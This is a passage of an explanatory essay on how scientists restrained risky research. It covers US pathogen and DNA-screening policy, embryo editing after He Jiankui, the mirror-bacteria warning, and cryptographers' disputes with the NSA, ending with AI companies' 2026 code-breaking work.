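A policy issued in May 2024 was meant to fix these problems. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it expanded the range of studies that needed special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have, which had worried many scientists. It also brought pandemic pathogens and other dual-use research into a single system. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He was disappointed that officials would still tell the public little about the research they reviewed.

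The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, but it never took effect. On 5 May President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also told funding agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects in the meantime. The White House missed its deadline by most of a year. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

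The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, goes much further than its predecessors. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously damage society and has, or is substantially likely to have, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it infects and re-creating an extinct one. The virologist and campaigner Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven had already appeared in the Fink Report 22 years earlier. A single review body outside the funding agencies will recommend whether to fund borderline proposals. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

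The policy relies heavily on researchers' honesty and judgement, as a code would. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into a dangerous category, although the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists may find the question hard to answer. Lipsitch told *Science* that the ways officials might carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping research in some of these broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

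The suspensions already in force give some support to that worry. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 were to remain suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review process are in place. (In August NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines, first issued in 1976, with a policy for all biohazards.)

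Funding conditions have clearly changed what researchers did, because agencies stopped projects that already had money. This also meant the restrictions held even when scientists objected. The government was less consistent, exempting nearly half the projects in its first pause and cancelling the 2024 policy the day before it was due to begin. Some of the 40 suspended projects may never have posed a pandemic risk, so the restrictions may have prevented fewer than 40 dangerous experiments.

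Nobody has published a good count of how much restricted work moved to private funders or other countries. The 2026 policy covers all researchers and institutions that receive federal life-science money and requires the institutions to report potentially dangerous work paid for by others. It only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. One bill, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create an independent board to review federal funding for life-science research, but privately funded laboratories would remain largely outside the board's control.

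### Companies that check DNA orders

Researchers can order specific stretches of DNA from companies. After the poliovirus experiment of 2002, some people in the industry worried that a customer might order pieces of a dangerous pathogen. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene synthesis companies could choose whether to use it, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome and received it by post, according to *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* in The Scientist.

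In 2009 five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for screening orders. Members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens, and a person examines any close match. Members also check the customer's identity and can refuse to sell. The American government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010. Consortium members have estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A supplier outside the consortium could still sell to a customer whom every member had refused.

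Companies had selfish reasons to screen. None would want to have supplied a terrorist, and membership in the consortium is good for a company's reputation. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a supplier, calls itself a "proud member" on its website. Some companies would therefore probably have screened without a shared norm. But screening costs money, and responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip it, as the government acknowledged in 2026. Large American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would bind the whole market, which suggests they find the voluntary norm costly and want their rivals to bear the cost too. They have still followed it for more than fifteen years.

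The screening was much weaker than its wide adoption implied. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, researchers with the FBI's approval placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. The fragments were harmless in themselves, and a malicious customer would still have needed considerable skill to misuse them.

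Microsoft researchers led a separate study of the screening software, published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and the software missed some of the designs. The tests ran entirely on computers, and nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The companies cooperated quickly with people looking for faults in their products, although no law required it.

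In 2024 the American government began to make the norm a condition of federal funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a rule that recipients of federal life-science money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. The order of May 2025 also called for this policy to be replaced, and the replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, certified suppliers will have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has tested. They must also verify customers and report suspicious orders. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely vouched for themselves. The new requirements come into full force in October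 2027.

Privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen them all, since running two systems would be awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, also let researchers avoid suppliers' checks. The policy requires only new machines to block jobs that approved software has not authorised. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, reports that the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall worries about the many older machines already in laboratories. She also points out that researchers can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

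Displacement could happen in any of these ways, but it is unclear whether it has. Suppliers do not routinely publish how many orders they refuse or what those customers do next. Some customers may give up, and the checks may deter a would-be attacker from ever placing an order, but neither outcome would leave much evidence.

As of early December 2026, no federal law required all American suppliers to screen, though bills were before both houses of Congress. Scientists and former White House officials had called for a mandatory system in June (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). California has had a law on purchases of synthetic genes since 2022, but it governs only purchases by the state's public universities (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the American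 advocacy group ARI (2026).

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also follows efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty. Foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers, and might then apply those standards to all their customers. This would work best if Congress made the rules cover the whole American market, because a foreign supplier can currently avoid them by giving up only its federally funded customers.

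## Embryo editing and mirror bacteria: agreements not to proceed

American advisers considered the bird-flu experiments of 2011 only after the laboratories had finished them. In two other fields, biologists tried to agree on limits beforehand. In 2015 one group said nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but within three years a scientist in China had done so. In 2024 another group said nobody should build mirror bacteria, and its members know of nobody who is now trying to.

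### The line drawn in 2015

When doctors edit genes in some of a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. An edit to an early embryo, however, can reach every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, spread quickly after 2012 and made heritable editing feasible for ordinary laboratories.

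In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. In a statement published by the US National Academies, the organisers concluded that research on edited human embryos should go ahead, but that nobody should use those embryos to establish a pregnancy. They also called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

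In a February 2017 report, a committee of the US academies said that trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and if there were no reasonable alternatives. Its conditions for such trials no longer included broad public agreement. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, read the report as permission.

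### The births of 2018

He Jiankui's project did not meet the committee's conditions. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and edited their embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing the sperm, and He's team did so. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. According to his own data, one twin kept a normal copy of the gene, so she cannot have gained the resistance he intended.

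The week the news broke, *The CRISPR Journal* published an article in which He Jiankui and his colleagues set out five ethical principles, including one that limited embryo editing to serious disease. The journal retracted the article because the authors had not disclosed their clinical work.

Several American scientists had known about the project but did not make it public. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello disapproved and asked to be left out of it. Matthew Porteus of Stanford told He Jiankui that the plan was reckless, and Stephen Quake, his former supervisor there, urged him to get ethical approval. Stanford later found that its staff had taken no part in the work.

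Merton had expected scientists to police one another. These scientists did disapprove, but they said so privately to the person who had already decided to go ahead, and they had no obvious body to report him to. In 2021, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a confidential reporting channel.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and two colleagues, who got lighter sentences, had forged ethics documents. Chinese rules for fertility clinics had long forbidden what they did, but no criminal law dealt with it specifically. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that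 since his release he has gone back to gene-editing research without government support.

### The argument over a moratorium

He Jiankui presented his results at a second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018. The organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but also said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials.

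Some scientists thought this was the wrong response to a broken norm. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA moratorium 45 years earlier. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice and consulted others first. The director of NIH strongly backed the proposal, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

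Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, did not sign. She preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would have no clear end and offer no path to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar and chaired the first two summits on editing, also opposed a fixed ban. Neither wanted anyone to go ahead yet, but they disagreed with the signatories about whether governments should adopt a formal moratorium that they would later have to lift. Governments never adopted the moratorium.

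In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year halt to heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). BioNews points out that the call has no legal force, and it was meant to guide legislators. The organisations repeated it that November in response to companies that wanted to normalise heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). They probably had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, since many of their members develop gene therapies for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

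### Companies that want to edit embryos

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups that were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, which its co-founder Cathy Tie attributed to a conflict between the founders. Tie then launched Origin Genomics in New York and promised that it would only do research and would work under an independent ethics board.

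By September 2026 Origin was testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). One couple had donated three embryos and invested in the company. Tie hopes Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considering trials with edited embryos.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, has reportedly raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovene summary of press reports, says the company has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company does not currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering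 trials.

As the companies describe it, this work stays within the limit set in 2015, because the summit's organisers wanted research on edited embryos to go ahead. While their methods are unready and American law forbids the next step, the companies also give up little by promising not to implant an embryo. The promise will be seriously tested if the methods start to look safe and investors want a product.

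Critics also doubt the companies' stated goal of preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. But investors and entrepreneurs are interested in enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, about 100 people discussed, among other things, engineering smarter and stronger children.

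### Why so few cases are known

As of early December 2026, the three children from He Jiankui's experiment were still the only publicly known people born from gene-edited embryos. There could be others the public doesn't know about, since an edited child would look like any other and a clinic that had broken the law would have good reason to keep quiet.

Technical flaws only partly explain the restraint, since they did not stop He Jiankui. Editing can miss some of an embryo's cells or damage DNA elsewhere in the genome. A clinic could ignore these risks, but they matter much more to anyone who wants to offer the treatment openly and be accountable for the results. Newer methods are more precise, though most scientists still consider edited pregnancies premature.

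Demand for embryo editing is also limited. A parent with one copy of a dominant disease mutation passes it on to half of the embryos on average. If a couple has five embryos, the chance that all of them carry it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, so most such couples can test their embryos and use an unaffected one. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one of three reasons for a ten-year halt. Embryo testing doesn't work for everyone, though. The couple who invested in Origin went through several rounds of IVF, obtained one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy.

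The best evidence about a scientist willing to go ahead comes from Russia, where the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples and would seek official approval. The health ministry called the idea premature, in line with the WHO's position, and no birth is known to have followed. Scientific opinion did not dissuade Rebrikov, but it probably helped the ministry to refuse. Many other governments already had rules. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that about 70 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos without exceptions, and none explicitly allowed them.

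Law therefore seems to have done the most to keep the number low since 2018, and the prison sentence showed that a government might enforce it. The norm has worked mainly through law and the caution of reputable clinics. Most scientists would probably have waited anyway for safety reasons, and the norm did not stop the one person known to have been determined to ignore it.

There are early signs that the work could move abroad. Soon after He Jiankui's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked him for training in embryo editing. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Nobody has documented a birth from such tourism.

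### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, as a left hand mirrors a right hand. In December 2024 scientists warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop these bacteria, which could then spread around the world and kill people, animals and plants.

Some of the scientists had wanted to build mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Ornes (2026) tells this history in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, published in *MIT Technology Review*.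 The foundation then awarded $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including those from mirror bacteria. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

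Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the four lead researchers on the American grant, joined the group and changed her mind. So did Michael Kay, another biochemist who had hoped to help create mirror life. Glass came to fear that his two decades of work on synthetic cells could contribute to a catastrophe.

All three were among the 38 people who signed *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Most of the signers had started out sceptical of the danger. The group recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe. They did not want new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

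In 2025 two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 people had backed a similar statement at the Asilomar anniversary meeting that February. The claim that this research has stopped comes from the campaigners themselves and is hard to check. Research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells continues, as the campaigners wanted, though it could also be used toward creating mirror bacteria. The researchers mainly gave up that goal and the work specific to it.

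Funders and international bodies responded quickly for a danger at least a decade away:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies said they would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ornes.
- In February 2026 the WHO published WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which found few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity and ambition.
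- In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for agreed "red lines" and suggested a dedicated international forum.
- In July the U.S. Government included the creation of mirror organisms in the research that federal money may not support.

As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to 虎嗅网.

### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical uses. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well.

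Settling this dispute by testing mirror bacteria would require making them first, but experiments with mirror molecules and immune cells could narrow it. The signers also disagree about how early in the work toward a living mirror cell the prohibition should begin. That question matters most to people like Zhu, who would lose useful work if the prohibition began early but almost none if it covered only the finished organism.

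George Church of Harvard signed the warning but told Harvard Magazine that earlier restrictions had backfired (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). His examples were the limits on recombinant DNA and President George W. Bush's restrictions on funding for embryonic stem cell research. In both cases, he said, the lack of federal money encouraged start-ups to continue the work. Recombinant DNA is a doubtful example, because companies largely followed the federal guidelines. But his general worry applies to mirror life. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising to build it and keep it safely contained (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*).

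### Cost, visibility and punishment

Adamala and her colleagues would probably have continued without the warning, since they had the money, the ambition and a project under way. The warning therefore changed their goal, but it has not yet prevented a mirror bacterium, because nobody could have built one by now. Stopping also required a fairly small sacrifice. Success was distant, other methods could make the same molecules, and the researchers could keep using most of their skills and continue much of their laboratory work. Nobody has yet had to abandon a mirror bacterium that was nearly finished or profitable, and no other group is known to have taken up the goal.

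Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made the halt hold. Researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had arrived, the field was small, no state had staked its competitive position on success, and the pioneers were willing to stop. Mint suggests that the halt needed all five, but a single case cannot show that. Embryo editing has attracted commercial money, so it lacks at least one of these conditions. Some families also badly want what it offers, and an edited baby can make a scientist famous or a company rich within a few years.

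Embryo editing is also easier to hide than work on a mirror bacterium. Building a mirror bacterium would take a large investment and several kinds of expertise, so a project would probably attract attention long before it succeeded. He Jiankui needed a small team, a fertility clinic and forged documents, and the public learned of the pregnancy only after the birth.

A doctor who implants an edited embryo risks prison in China and elsewhere, while a scientist who tries to make a mirror bacterium would mostly risk losing grants and reputation. After one edited birth, the threat of prison can still deter other doctors and prevent further harm. If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, punishment after the first escape would come too late to prevent the damage.

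## Cryptographers, the NSA and voluntary review of papers

Campaigners against mirror bacteria asked scientists to give up a goal. In cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, the US government mostly asked researchers to show it their papers before publishing. Most academic cryptographers instead adopted the norm of publishing strong codes, and attacks on weak ones, for anyone to use. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet, and the companies that owned the models agreed to keep the details secret.

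### Ciphers with a public key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone could use to encrypt a message and a private one to decrypt it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method the next year, now called RSA. The recipient multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Working out the 7 requires knowing the two primes. They are easy to find for 33, but nobody had published a fast way to find them for a product hundreds of digits long.

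The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had until then employed most of the country's experts on codes. It had two reasons to fear publication. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, and papers on breaking ciphers might show them which of their existing ciphers were weak.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new work. Writing as a private member and without mentioning his employer, he warned that sending cryptographic papers abroad without a licence might break the arms export regulations, which treated codes as munitions. Hellman and his students were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyers thought he could lawfully speak but worried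 about the students, so Hellman presented their papers himself while they stood beside him. MIT held back thousands of copies of the RSA report, which readers of *Scientific American* had requested, until its lawyers were satisfied. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

A Senate committee found no evidence that the NSA had told Meyer to write. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their own ideas would be unconstitutional.

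The government had more power over inventors. A 1951 law let it order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, on pain of prison. In April 1978 it sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Davida's university protested, and the inventors went to the press. The government lifted both orders within the year. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, called the order against Davida a bureaucratic error.

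In January 1979 Inman took the unusual step of arguing his case in a public speech. He said that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the country's ability to gather intelligence, and suggested that the government might need new legal powers. Researchers also saw a threat to their funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project because the NSA wanted to fund them. He did not want the NSA's money, and feared that he might lose control over publication if he took it.

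### The study group of 1981

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members came from universities and from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial, although Inman would have liked a law. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to colleagues or journals. The agency would reply promptly, ask for any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the advice.

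Hellman, who had gone ahead despite Meyer's warning, supported the plan. A voluntary scheme let the NSA point out a real danger, and Congress might have imposed something worse if researchers had refused to cooperate.

Davida dissented, arguing that banks, hospitals and ordinary people would soon depend on computers and would need codes that outsiders had tried hard to break. He also argued that review by an agency that benefits from weak codes would discourage people from entering the field and do little to stop foreigners from making the same discoveries. He thought the NSA should protect its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else.

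Nobody seems to have published a full count of the papers that authors submitted or the changes the NSA requested, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In the best-known case, a company agreed to withhold a paper, but it became public anyway. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, describing two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed because it was a large government contractor. But someone had already given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who was not part of the agreement and believed that cryptography should be public, and he posted it on the internet.

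The scheme faded without anyone formally defeating it. Breit's 1940 committee had worked because journal editors sent it the papers, whereas cryptography journals did not make NSA review a condition of publication. Authors also had no wartime reason to cooperate. The field soon had its own international association and conferences, and many of its best researchers worked outside the United States. In 1987 Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had already presented work at conferences when the government put a secrecy order on their American patent application for it. The government soon withdrew the order.

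The scheme probably changed a few papers and had little effect on the field, judging by the three tests used for the other cases. Most authors had written nothing the NSA wanted to suppress. The others could refuse its requests without formal penalty, and researchers abroad were free to publish similar results.

### Publishing as a principle

Davida's position gradually became the field's norm. It partly served researchers' interests, since academics build careers by publishing. It also had a technical justification, because designers are bad at finding the flaws in their own ciphers and users can reasonably trust only ciphers that many experts have tried to break. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, activists who met through a mailing list begun in 1992, added a political justification. They thought people should not depend on governments or companies to respect their privacy, and that programmers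 should give people the means to protect it themselves.

In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill saying that communications providers should ensure the government could read messages when the law allowed. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, rushed to finish PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt email with public keys, and gave it away. It reached other countries almost at once. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. He earned nothing from the first version and risked prison, so his actions are hard to explain by self-interest.

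In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption while keeping the government's ability to listen to encrypted calls. Its Clipper chip scrambled telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key and would hand over the halves when investigators had legal authority. With each call the chip sent a block of data identifying its key, which the receiving chip checked with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then use the encryption without giving the government access. This took about 42 minutes on average. Few people bought the phones anyway. Buyers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to want a phone that the U.S. government could tap.

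The export rules were a bigger obstacle. Through most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find one in eight days. A 128-bit key, which the same companies could sell at home, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

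Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short program showing how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The government let people export hash functions but not ciphers, and the State Department told him he would need an arms licence to publish the program. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its opinion to hear the case again with more judges. Before it did, the administration announced new rules, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could export strong encryption to most customers after a single review, and anyone could post freely available source code after notifying the government.

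### Who won the export dispute?

The researchers' norm was only one cause of this change, and probably not the largest. Software companies had lobbied for years, and a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. Online shopping needed encryption that customers trusted, and foreign companies were selling products that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, which is unusually clear evidence that the rules had displaced work to other countries. Even without Zimmermann or Bernstein, commercial pressure would probably still have opened the market within a few years.

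Litigation explains some features of the new rules that commercial pressure does not. Companies mainly wanted to sell finished products, and a rule written for them alone could still have required individuals to get a licence before publishing code. The exemption for public source code was close to what Bernstein had demanded. The government was also at risk of losing his case for good when it changed the rules, although the ruling against it was decided by a close vote and never became final.

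People who followed the norm brought such cases, tested the government's designs and gave away alternatives. Zimmermann, at least, kept to it despite the personal consequences. The norm also made the controls look futile, because officials were restricting the export of methods that foreigners could already download. Still, the cypherpunks might have waited much longer for the rules they wanted if large companies had not wanted the same ones for different reasons.

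### Rogaway's complaint

The norm of publishing did not cover what cryptographers should work on. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting communications on a vast scale and spending heavily to weaken commercial encryption. In a December 2015 lecture, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis asked why thousands of cryptographers had done so little to prevent this.

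Rogaway's central claim was that cryptography shifts power because it determines who can learn what about whom, so choosing a research problem is a political choice, whether or not it feels like one. He illustrated this with two papers from the early 1980s. David Chaum showed how to hide who was writing to whom by passing messages through a chain of computers, each of which collects a batch, removes one layer of encryption and forwards the messages in a different order. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali precisely defined what it means for encryption to reveal nothing about a message. Academic cryptographers built their field around definitions and proofs like theirs, while work like Chaum's developed largely in a separate community. Encryption became very good at hiding what people said, but governments learned a great deal from records of whom they spoke to.

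Rogaway also argued that technical definitions can conceal political assumptions. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address can conveniently serve as the public key, but a central authority has to issue the private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. Papers on the subject usually took this authority for granted. Rogaway worried about the growth of military funding and urged colleagues to think about whom their work would serve before they took the money. He recommended more work on anonymous messaging and other tools against mass surveillance, and less on elegant constructions that ordinary people would probably never use.

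One reply is that nobody can reliably predict which constructions those are. Rogaway doubted the practical value of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In 2024 Apple began using homomorphic encryption so that an iPhone can look up an unknown caller without revealing the caller's identity to the server. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, took decades to move from theory to privacy products. If cryptographers had chosen problems by their visible social value, they might have neglected both.

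Others object to the politics. Police forces argue that strong private messaging protects serious criminals, so building it harms some people as well as helping others. Rogaway thought mass surveillance was the greater danger, but a cryptographer could accept that problem choice is political and still disagree with him about which danger is greater. In a 2020 lecture, Seny Kamara of Brown University agreed that cryptography is political but argued that it mostly served governments, companies and the cypherpunks' own idea of privacy, and paid too little attention to what marginalised people needed.

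There is little evidence that the lecture changed what the field as a whole studies. Rogaway followed his own advice and worked with colleagues on encryption whose keys are too large for an intruder to copy unnoticed. Martin Albrecht and others at Royal Holloway, University of London later attacked a messaging app promoted to protesters and interviewed protesters in Hong Kong about their security, which is close to what he had asked for. Research on secure messaging also grew. But engineers had begun building the Signal protocol into WhatsApp in 2014, and the field's international association had condemned mass surveillance the same year. Snowden's disclosures prompted both of these as well as the lecture, so Rogaway should not be credited with everything that followed. A proper test would compare how the topics and funding of papers changed after 2015 in cryptography and in a neighbouring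 field.

### What the AI companies withheld in 2026

By 2026 AI models could do original research on breaking codes. At first the companies followed the academic norm. In July Anthropic, a leading AI company, published two attacks found with its Claude model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the timing ideal. The world was already replacing RSA and related methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test the replacements before everyone relied on them.

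The companies were already reporting more serious progress in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work.

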